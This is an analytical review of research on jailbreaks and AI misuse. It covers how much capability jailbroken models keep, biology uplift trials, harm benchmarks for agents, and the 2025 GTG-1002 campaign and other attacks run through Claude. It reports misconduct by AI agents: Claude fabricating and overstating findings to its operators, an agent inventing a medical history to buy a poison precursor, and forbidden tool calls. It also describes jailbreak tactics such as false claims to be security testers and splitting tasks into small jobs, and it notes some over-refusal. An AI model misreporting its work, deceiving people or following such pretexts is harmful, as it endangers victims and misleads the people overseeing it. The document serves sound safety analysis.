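The jailbreak tax, the proportion of a model's accuracy lost under a jailbreak, varied widely between methods. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 normally solved 93.9% of the arithmetic problems. One jailbreak, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target complies, had a tax of about 91%, so the model solved only about 8% of the problems it answered. Other methods barely reduced its accuracy, including one that told the model to disregard the instruction to refuse, so the restrictions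 had not damaged the model's ability. A method's success at overcoming refusals did not predict its tax. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two methods got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

Nikolić and colleagues expected that larger models might lose less accuracy when jailbroken, but the loss stayed similarly high for most attacks on Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. This could have given developers some reassurance, because if jailbreaks made even strong models less capable, an attacker who got past the safeguards would still not get the model's full help.

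### Twenty-eight jailbreaks on Claude

Anthropic researchers have since undermined that hope. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from bounty participants and professional testers who had attacked real safeguards. Nineteen disguise the request in some kind of code, and the other nine use methods such as role-play or planted instructions.

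The researchers used five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, that the models would normally answer. They tried each jailbreak with ten ways of asking the question, such as requesting an explanation first, and kept the best result. They did the same without a jailbreak to measure the models' normal accuracy.

Haiku 4.5, for example, correctly answered 64.6% of graduate-level science questions normally and an average of 39.1% when jailbroken. Its relative loss was

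$$\frac{64.6-39.1}{64.6}\approx 39.5\%.$$

The table compares Haiku 4.5 with the strongest configuration, Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort. The losses are calculated from the accuracies that Zhu and colleagues report.

| Questions | Haiku 4.5, normal and jailbroken | Loss | Opus 4.6, normal and jailbroken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology facts related to weapons | 82.2%, 55.1% | 33.0% | 89.9%, 87.8% | 2.3% |
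| Laboratory protocols | 53.7%, 37.5% | 30.2% | 66.7%, 66.7% | 0.0% |
| Virology problems | 47.9%, 32.7% | 31.7% | 71.9%, 67.4% | 6.3% |
| DNA cloning plans | 57.6%, 39.7% | 31.1% | 97.0%, 73.2% | 24.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 64.6%, 39.1% | 39.5% | 92.4%, 87.3% | 5.5% |
| Average | | 33.1% | | 7.7% |

The jailbreak reduced Opus 4.6's performance very little on four of the five sets. The cloning questions account for nearly two-thirds of its average loss, and even on those the jailbroken Opus did far better than Haiku did without a jailbreak. An attacker cares more about the quality of the answers than about how much the jailbreak reduced it, and the jailbroken Opus also beat an unhindered Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model, on every set.

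Extra reasoning explains part of the improvement. Without it, Opus 4.6 lost an average of about 11%, hardly less than its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

### Why stronger models lose less

A model must decode a coded request before it can answer, and some jailbreaks also make it write the answer in code. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three models and found a correlation of 0.79 between successful decoding and correct answers. Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. Once a model can decode a request reliably, the code has little effect on its answer.

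Jailbreaks that do not use codes mostly leave the question readable. The performance loss they caused fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, the next model up, and generally stayed below 10% for the models above that.

Jailbreaks that added more tokens to the prompt also tended to reduce the models' accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The text's perplexity, a measure of how unusual it is, made no clear difference.

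Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that require reasoning than on those that require recall. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on graduate-level science and 12.0% on biology facts. Without a jailbreak, reasoning before answering had improved accuracy by about 25 percentage points on the science questions and only one point on the facts. Zhu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that following a complicated jailbreak may use some of the capacity needed for reasoning, and that small mistakes then build up over many steps.

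The results for the strongest configuration do not fully fit that account. Reasoning raised its score by 33 points on both the science and the cloning questions, yet it lost 5.5% on the science questions and 24.5% on the cloning questions. Length may explain the difference better. The cloning questions are long, and the median jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to them, compared with about 2,200 for the science questions.

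Differences between the attacks may explain why larger models did not help in the earlier study. Nikolić and colleagues compared three sizes of model from one generation, and the attacks that reduced accuracy most used another language model to rewrite the prompt. Rewriting can bury or distort a question in ways that a more capable model cannot undo. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and codes, which preserve the question for any model able to recover it. The two results are compatible if greater capability helps a model decode a question but not repair a badly altered one, although neither study tested this directly.

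### How far the multiple-choice results reach

Zhu and colleagues tested one company's models on harmless questions and assumed that jailbreaks would reduce accuracy by a similar amount on harmful ones. Most of the jailbreaks they tested would not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. An important exception is the automated search that the UK AI Security Institute published in February 2026, which evades those classifiers almost every time and reduced the strongest configuration's accuracy by only about 2%.

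Multiple-choice questions can make a jailbroken model look more capable than it is, because it can get a quarter of the answers right by guessing among four options. After subtracting that quarter, Haiku's loss of accuracy on graduate-level science rises from 39.5% to about 64%, while Opus's rises only from 5.5% to about 8%. In five of the ten ways of asking, the model also received the answer options in plain text after reasoning about the disguised question, which gave it another clue if it had only partly decoded the question. A real attacker has no answer options to give the model and no answer key for finding out which way of asking works best.

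A small experiment with longer tasks gave a very different result. A version of Opus 4.6 without safety training carried out 30 biology research tasks as an agent, using tools and delegating work to other copies of the model. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak and lost an average of 40% of that score under nine jailbreaks. The loss ranged from under 2% to about 76%.

The 40% figure is hard to interpret. At first, the agent decoded its instructions and did the rest of the work in plain text, where a monitor could have caught it. The researchers therefore told it to keep using the code throughout, but it did so only some of the time. A better-designed attack might reduce the agent's performance less, while one that kept all the work hidden might reduce it more.

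Zhu and colleagues conclude that a developer arguing that a model is safe to release should not count on jailbreaks to weaken it. The evidence supports this conclusion, which requires only that some effective jailbreaks weaken the model very little. The evidence does not establish that a jailbroken model is nearly as useful as an unrestricted one for a project lasting months.

### From retained ability to uplift

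A jailbroken model can keep all its ability and still give an attacker no uplift, if a search engine would have worked just as well. For the StrongREJECT benchmark, Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing the replies would do no harm. A perfect StrongREJECT score therefore shows that a jailbreak works, but it is almost no evidence of uplift.

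To measure uplift, researchers give some people access to a model, restrict others to the internet, and compare the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave about half of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

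Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the comparison is weak. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with models and 19% with only the internet. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

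Other measurements suggest that the models helped a little. Among people with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

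One explanation for the small effect is that laboratory work depends on skills that people learn by watching and practising. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The 2025 models also frequently gave incorrect advice, according to an analysis of the trial's transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026). Newer models gave more accurate advice, so a repeat of the trial with current models might well find a larger effect.

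### Larger gains at a computer

Models have helped people much more with work that needs no laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The paper describes people with models as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with models beat experts restricted to the internet on three of the four question sets with expert scores.

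On many of the tasks, the models alone did better than the novices who used them. Some novices evidently failed to get a model's best answer, or got it but did not trust it. Such people might gain less from a jailbroken model than its benchmark accuracy suggests, unless they just copied its answers.

On one long virology task, people with models did no better than people without them. Everyone had received the scientific paper describing the key method, so the models could not help by finding it. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, but the result still illustrates how much uplift depends on what the comparison group has. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-person planning trial that compared the company's new model with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, rather than with the internet alone. The trial found no statistically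 significant gain.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from the two main trials that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. The trials used different tasks and people, so comparing them cannot show how much greater.

Stronger models also seem to help more with planning. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two trials from 2024, one with 15 teams and one with 30 experts, that found no significant uplift, and a later trial that reported scores 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it. In 2026 Anthropic tested a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in two further trials. In one, people using it to write a virology protocol made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*,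 a set of online notes on the results. Nobody wrote a complete protocol. The other trial asked for plans for a biological catastrophe, and the graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed.

By June 2026, Anthropic was more worried. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but did not think the model had crossed the company's threshold for designing new kinds of weapon.

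### What the trials say about jailbroken models

None of these trials compared people using a jailbroken model with people using the same model unrestricted. Participants in the laboratory trial had no classifiers to get past. Since jailbreaking takes time and may make the answers worse, their results show roughly the most that similar people could have gained by jailbreaking the same models. Other attackers might gain more if they know more biology, work in a team or use a newer model.

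Zhang and colleagues left the models' ordinary safeguards in place and report that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty in overcoming them. They go too far in taking this as evidence that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. The figure comes from participants' written comments, and some participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it, or never met a refusal. They were also answering benchmark questions, many of which a model could reasonably treat as legitimate science. The finding shows that safeguards did little to stop people getting help with these questions in 2025. It doesn't show that most novices could jailbreak a model into helping with a weapon.

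Multiplying a trial's result by the accuracy that a jailbroken model retains would also be a mistake, because small losses per answer can compound over a project. Suppose a project needs 20 correct answers in a row, and an unrestricted model gets each one right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. A jailbreak that removes 7.7% of the model's accuracy lowers the chance for each answer to about 87.7%, and the chance for all 20 to about 7%, a drop of four-fifths.

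That calculation applies to someone who follows every answer without noticing mistakes. An expert who can recognise a bad answer and ask again would lose far less, and so would a novice whose experiments fail quickly and cheaply enough to reveal the error. The jailbreak tax therefore probably protects best against people with the least knowledge, the group studied in both main trials. Luca Righetti, a senior researcher on the laboratory trial, and his co-authors warn that their results are not an estimate of the worst case. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for researchers to pilot trials of expert uplift now, and adds that nobody yet knows whether trials of this kind overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

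## Tests in which the model can act through tools

Participants in the uplift trials had to carry out the models' advice themselves. An agent can do some of that work for its user. It consists of a language model and a program that connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. The model writes a tool call, the program runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model marks the task as finished.

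A chatbot asked about forged passports has to produce only one answer. An agent told to obtain a forged passport must plan the steps, call the right tools in the right order, try something else when a search finds nothing, and continue to the end. It can refuse at any step, and even a late refusal can spoil the attacker's plan, whereas a chatbot that stops halfway through an answer has already revealed the first half. An agent can also fail without refusing, so counting only completed tasks may make a model look safe when it is just not capable enough to finish them.

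### AgentHarm

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) measured refusal and competence separately. Its results are out of date because developers have since replaced the models it tested, but later researchers have built on its design.

AgentHarm, a benchmark by a team mostly from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, has 110 explicitly malicious tasks, ten in each of 11 categories such as fraud, cybercrime, harassment and terrorism. Each task comes in four versions, with more or less detail and with or without a hint about which tool to call first, for a total of 440. In one task, the agent has to find a passport forger on the dark web and email an order. All 104 tools are simulations, short programs that return prepared results, so the search returns invented websites and no email is sent.

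Each task has its own handwritten checklist, with items such as whether the agent used the necessary tools and wrote to the right address. An agent can earn partial credit. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether the email really orders a passport, and a separate judge decides whether the agent refused. The researchers also wrote a harmless version of every task to measure how well each model did when it had no reason to refuse.

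If $R$ is the share of tasks the agent refuses and $C$ is its average score on the rest, its overall score is roughly

$$(1-R)\times C.$$

The formula is approximate because an agent that refuses late may already have earned some marks.

The researchers' jailbreak was a fixed text that had worked on chatbots. They adapted it slightly for tools, tuned it mainly on a single task, and used it once per task.

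| Model | Refused, no jailbreak | Score, no jailbreak | Refused, jailbreak | Score, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 0.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 13.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 16.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.4% | 15.7% | 3.5% | 56.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.7% | 11.1% | 90.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 91.2% | 4.3% | 92.0% | 4.3% |

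In AgentHarm, Mistral Large 2 rarely refused harmful tasks even without a jailbreak. The jailbreak removed most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals, and the model then averaged 81.9% on the harmful tasks it attempted, compared with 82.0% on the harmless versions. It lost almost no ability, whereas the agent of Zhu and colleagues lost an average of 40% on biology research tasks. The jailbreak in AgentHarm left the request in plain English, and the AgentHarm tasks were much shorter than the biology tasks.

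The same text had no effect on the largest Llama model and made Claude 3 Haiku refuse more often. Low scores did not always come from refusals. Under the jailbreak, Claude 3 Opus refused 41.7% of tasks and scored 45.7%, while the smallest Llama 3.1 model refused fewer tasks (33.3%) but scored only 27.5%. The Llama models often had trouble writing tool calls in the required format.

Retries helped here too. With more randomness in its output, the jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 65.1% on one attempt and 79.7% when the researchers kept the best of five. Outside a simulation, the other four attempts would also have sent emails or changed files, so an attacker could not simply discard them.

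### A real computer and real phones

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, replaced the simulated tools with a real operating system, isolated from other internet users. They gave nine models command-line access, the system password and 52 tasks, such as disabling the firewall or adding a hidden account. A program then inspected the machine to check, for example, whether the firewall was off.

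Without any jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 90% of the tasks and refused 2%. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 54% and GPT-5 completed 42%. To separate refusal from inability, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet harmless tasks of the same difficulty. It refused none of them, and its success rate rose from 59.6% to 82.7%. Safety training had therefore prevented some of the harmful tasks, but well under half of those the model was able to do.

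Some of these tasks are not clearly harmful. A system administrator may have good reason to list the login keys on a machine or recover a file's password, and the agents had administrator access. Complying with such a request is weaker evidence of a safety failure than complying with a request for a forged passport.

The models did much worse when they had to use a screen and mouse. GPT-5's success rate fell from 42% to 21%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 65% to 17%. Agents opened irrelevant programs and got stuck in them. These mistakes protect people only until the next generation of models, and a test from June 2026 suggests that many of them have already disappeared.

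In that test, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, ran agents on physical phones with live commercial apps. They drew their tasks from regulations and published violations, including scams, harassment, fake reviews and purchases of controlled goods. The instructions were in ordinary language with no jailbreak. These are the results on 50 tasks:

| Model | Refused | Completed |
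|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 6% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro (ByteDance) | 20% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 86% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (open-weight) | 0% | 78% |
| AutoGLM-Phone (open-weight) | 0% | 96% |

Gemini completed every task it did not refuse. In a separate run, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 invented a medical history, obtained a prescription from an online doctor, and ordered and paid for a drug that could be an ingredient in a highly toxic substance.

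An attacker has little reason to jailbreak GPT-5.4 for tasks that GUI-Owl does without refusing. GUI-Owl runs on a single consumer graphics card and took an average of 58 seconds per task, compared with 78 seconds for a person and 320 for Gemini. Its developer cannot ban people who run it at home, although the apps they use it on can still ban them.

The refusal figures are hard to interpret because the benchmark defines misuse broadly. About 12% of the original cases fall under "social polarization", which includes flaunting wealth and arguing against marriage. Developers outside China may never have trained their models to refuse such requests. But models also failed to refuse requests that almost everyone would recognise as harmful. When Sun and colleagues recorded only the first response to each of 1,381 instructions, Gemini refused 7.2% of those involving harassment and 1.4% of those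 involving fraud. A model that considers only the action on the screen will have difficulty distinguishing a scam message from an ordinary one.

*Code as a Weapon* (2026) argues that coding agents should refuse more reliably than general chatbots, because complying with a single harmful request is more serious when the result is malicious code. However, *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes an experiment in which putting a model inside a coding agent raised the success rate of jailbreaks by a factor of 1.6 on average. At most a third of the programs from successful jailbreaks ran without changes.

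Developers now run such tests before release. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused too many legitimate ones. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. It was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify. This weakness is useful to attackers because any of them can claim to have the owner's permission.

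### Whether refusal in chat carries over to actions

Refusal learned in chat carries over only partly to tool use. Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote most of their tasks as questions that a chatbot could answer without tools. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the questions and 50.0% of the corresponding tasks. Under the jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 72.7% of the questions and 29.5% of the tasks. However, rewriting a request changes more than whether tools are available, and Claude 3 Haiku refused more tasks than questions under the jailbreak.

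Tian and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving models 52 common malicious requests in identical words, once as a chatbot and once as an agent. Only the system prompt and access to tools differed. The rate of harmful success rose from 4% as a chatbot to 21% as an agent for Claude 4 Sonnet, and from 10% to 44% for Llama 3.3 70B. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports the same problem in models that handle images. The tools in its experiments included one for zooming into a picture and one for reading the text in it.

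The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* reports that Anthropic found misuse of its own models through a graphical interface, and that such misuse was rare or absent in text conversations. The company concluded that its standard training was "likely less effective in GUI settings".

A model's reply can also contradict its actions. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models as workplace assistants with simulated tools. Users asked for things the assistant should not provide, such as patient records, sometimes using known jailbreaks. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided every forbidden tool call in 80% of runs, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Adding an instruction to check authorisation before acting raised GPT-5.2's figure from 31% to 73%.

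Even with that instruction, there were 219 runs across the six models in which the model made a forbidden call and then refused in its final reply. By definition, the replies in these runs contained no personal data. In some, the model may have fetched the records and then declined to pass them on. The call would still be serious if it had exported data or changed a grade. With the neutral prompt, GPT-5.2 more often made a forbidden call and also put personal data in its reply, doing so in 46% of runs.

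Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of Claude's lead to its reluctance to use tools. Claude made no tool call in 74% of the runs with a neutral prompt, and when they counted only runs with at least one call, all six models were safe in just 11% to 24% of them. That adjustment is too harsh on Claude, because a model that successfully refuses also makes no call, so the adjustment removes most of the successes. To tell caution from general reluctance, one would also have to measure how often the model uses tools for legitimate requests.

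In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside five open-weight models. They wrote 384 harmful requests in matching versions for chat and for tool use. Of the requests a model refused in chat, 10% (Command R 7B) to 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary tool version.

This measure leaves out requests that a model answered in chat but did not act on when it had tools. Gemma 3 27B failed to refuse 37% of the harmful requests in chat but made unsafe calls on only 17% with tools, and two of the other models showed the same pattern. This is partly because some models seldom called a tool at all. The tool versions of the requests also named particular tools, so their wording differed from the chat versions. The experiment shows that a refusal in chat does not guarantee a safe action with tools, but it does not show that tools make every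 model more dangerous overall.

Gupta and colleagues then measured the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had described. It was less active in four of the five models when tools were available. In all five, if one unsafe and one safe run were picked at random, activity would be weaker in the unsafe run 76% to 86% of the time. Restoring the activity to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from using tools. Weaker activity is probably part of the cause of unsafe calls, but it leaves much unexplained.

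The phone experiments support the same conclusion. When Sun and colleagues asked GUI-Owl whether instructions were harmful, it identified 68.8% of them correctly, but it never refused when given the same kind of instruction as a task. Training on conversations may make a model better at recognising harm without making it much less likely to cause harm.

### Tools on the attacker's side

"An adversary with tools" can mean two things. In the tests above, the target model has tools, which increase the damage a jailbreak can do. In other tests, such as those of Nasr and colleagues and of Jain and colleagues, the attacker uses scripts and other models as tools, which make a jailbreak easier to find even when the target is an ordinary chatbot.

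Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver found in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) that reasoning models can plan and conduct jailbreak conversations with other models without human supervision. An attacker can therefore get from a model some of the skill and persistence that Scale AI's human testers had to supply.

Few tests combine a model that can act through tools with an attacker who adapts to its responses. AgentHarm gives the model tools, but its attacker sends one fixed text and never replies. The attacker in the phone test does not use a jailbreak. Completion rates in such tests could rise considerably if a second model rewrote each refused task, but nobody can calculate the increase from experiments that study tool use and adaptive attacks separately.

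Who controls the target's tools also matters. Cartagena and Teixeira tested a program that blocked forbidden calls before they reached the data. The models attempted such calls about as often with the program as without it, but the share of runs that leaked personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points with a neutral prompt. A hospital can install such a program around its own records, but not on the laptop of a criminal who has connected a model to their own tools. In that case, the defence again depends on the model and its provider.

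### Short tasks with nobody watching

Researchers have good ethical reasons to keep harmful agents away from real people. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark from November, uses fictitious people, isolated machines and two purpose-built applications. Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that simulated tools make tasks easier and less realistic. Real websites change, require passwords and block automated visitors. Simulations can also understate what an agent can do, because their scoring may cover only some of the ways to finish a task. Sun and colleagues compared their phone runs with a test based on recorded screens. Of 250 runs, 113 succeeded on the phone but failed in the recorded version, apparently mostly because the agent took a different route.

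The tasks are short as well. AgentHarm's tasks need three or four different tools on average, Tian and colleagues stopped each run after 15 steps, and the phone agents had a limit of 30 steps. A campaign of several weeks would give an agent many more chances to make a mistake or refuse, and its operator more chances to correct it.

None of the targets in these tests actively resisted the attack. The firewall that Tian and colleagues' agents disabled protected a machine nobody was using. The phone test was the most realistic, but a person approved every action and usually blocked the final harmful one, such as the tap that would have sent a message, so the apps' defences against spam and fraud had little to detect. The test also counted mass reporting or commenting as a success after only two actions, which is weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that these agents may be ready for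 misuse at scale. Anthropic had a similar difficulty when it tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training could run an influence campaign. The score fell in the range the company associates with a higher level of risk, but the targets were simulated people, and Anthropic called the result inconclusive.

No one suspends the attacker's account in these tests, either. Tian and colleagues tested whether other language models could spot harmful agents from their actions, and the monitors were right only 77% of the time on average. If a monitor were equally accurate on harmful and harmless sessions, and one session in 10,000 were harmful, it would raise about 2,300 false alarms per 10,000 sessions and probably catch the one real case. A provider could not ban people on that basis. The monitors improved by up to 13% when they first summarised the agent's actions, presumably because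 many single commands look like ordinary administration. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign worked under conditions that these tests leave out. They attacked real targets over several days, and their provider could detect them.

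## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into the networks of companies and governments. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry replied that China does not support hacking. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operation was probably the first documented cyberattack to run at scale with little human intervention.

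The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but did not give an exact number or name the victims. Some coverage confused the number of targets with the number of breaches. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for example, reported that the group breached at least 30 organisations.

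Anthropic did not publish how long the campaign lasted. After detecting it, the company spent ten days investigating, banning accounts as it found them, and notifying victims and authorities. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the operators mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. The campaign presumably lasted at least a couple of weeks, since that pattern would not show in less time.

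### How people and Claude divided the work

The operators built a program that ran several copies of Claude Code at once. A person entered a target, and the program broke the attack into small technical jobs, gave them to the copies, and used the results to choose the next jobs. Claude mostly used open-source tools that professional security testers also use.

Claude mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its likely intelligence value. People chose the targets and made the most consequential decisions, such as when to move from scanning to breaking in and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

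Anthropic based this estimate on the number, speed and pattern of requests, but did not publish the calculation. The human share appears even smaller in its two worked examples. In the first, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the second, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. If the shortest times in each example are paired, and likewise the longest, people accounted for about 3% to 5% of the total working time.

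Neither measure seems to include the program, which people had to design and build before the first attack. Klein called this the hardest part of the system. He estimated that without AI the campaign would have needed a team of about ten. The group therefore saved much labour but still needed considerable skill of its own.

### A false identity

Claude's training should have made it refuse to break into other people's networks. The operators got around this training by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and presenting the work as defensive tests. They also split the work into small jobs, a method researchers have studied in controlled experiments, so each request looked legitimate by itself.

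This deception is hard to prevent because honest security testers make the same requests. Only the tester has the network owner's permission, and a model cannot check that by reading a message. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 showed that its later models still had the problem. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic now sends riskier requests that could come from either attackers or defenders through a programme that verifies defensive users. The check therefore depends on who the user is instead of how convincing they sound.

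Refusals did not stop the group, but monitoring eventually detected its sustained activity, which at its peak reached thousands of requests, several per second. By then the group had breached some of its targets. Anthropic also found evidence that the operators had passed their access to victims' networks to other teams. If so, banning the operators' Claude accounts would not have removed the intruders from those networks.

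### Invented findings

Claude often overstated its results to the operators and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check every result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The errors probably hindered this group less than similar errors would hinder a novice in a laboratory. An operator can test a password in seconds, but someone following a flawed biology protocol may need weeks to discover that a step was wrong, and may never learn which one.

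### What critics doubted

Security researchers objected most to the lack of technical evidence. Companies that disclose an attack usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses or files the attackers used, so that others can search their own systems for them. Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that defenders could do nothing with the report and that existing tools could already detect the methods it described. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other partners, but this did not let independent researchers check the account.

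Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but asked which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had stepped in and how reliable the output was. Others questioned the company's motives. The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the incident that the senator was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour established companies.

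The dispute over autonomy, also covered in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), is partly about wording. Anthropic's report refers to "minimal human oversight". Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic", and that a person had to review Claude's list of a target's systems before Claude could go on to the next stage. Both descriptions can be true, since a person can make every important decision in a few minutes a day. But someone who read only the report's summary would probably imagine less supervision than Klein described.

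Anthropic's later research partly supports Beaumont's view that the methods were ordinary. Guru and colleagues compared banned accounts using a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of attackers whom Anthropic rated as medium risk. It still received the maximum risk score of 100, because it connected those techniques into an attack that Claude could carry out mostly alone.

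Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why a Chinese state group that could have used a private model would choose an American service whose owner might be watching. She suggested that the group wanted to be seen. It may also have found Claude better at the job, and no public evidence settles the question.

### Other attacks in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic had already reported in August 2025 that a criminal relied heavily on Claude Code to steal data from organisations in several sectors and extort money from them. People directed that operation much more closely than GTG-1002's.

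Starting in December 2025, an unknown hacker spent about a month attacking Mexican government agencies with Claude's help. Gambit Security, an Israeli company that investigated the attack, found that Claude first warned the user about malicious intent, then complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks (quoted in Schneier, *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*). According to a social media post reproduced in Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico*, Claude complied because the hacker persisted and claimed to be doing legitimate security work. If that is right, a lone hacker used much the same pretext as GTG-1002.

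The hacker also tried OpenAI's models. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), OpenAI said that its tools had refused and that it had banned the accounts. One provider's refusals don't stop an attacker who can get another provider's model to comply.

Amazon's threat analysts found that a Russian-speaking attacker had used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries, as Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* reports. When an attacker spreads work over several services, each company can see only part of it.

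The largest collection of cases is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September. Among the cyberattacks it covers are these:

- A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected its malware, AI agents rebuilt the malware until it passed.
- Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations and ran a continuous search for unknown software flaws.
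- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, took login tokens belonging to more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work.
- A single French-speaking activist attacked political parties, media and related organisations, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets.

These cases make Anthropic's claims about GTG-1002's autonomy more believable, although Anthropic reported them too. They also show that such methods have spread well beyond states. Anyone can now download a program that does much of what GTG-1002's operators had to build their own tools to do, and several of the attackers used one. People still generally chose the targets and decided how to profit. Some of the most serious breaches happened in operations where a person directed every step, so autonomy is a poor measure of harm.

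### Stolen and resold access

The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. The activist switched between keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. One of the ShinyHunters attackers used a stolen key for about three weeks.

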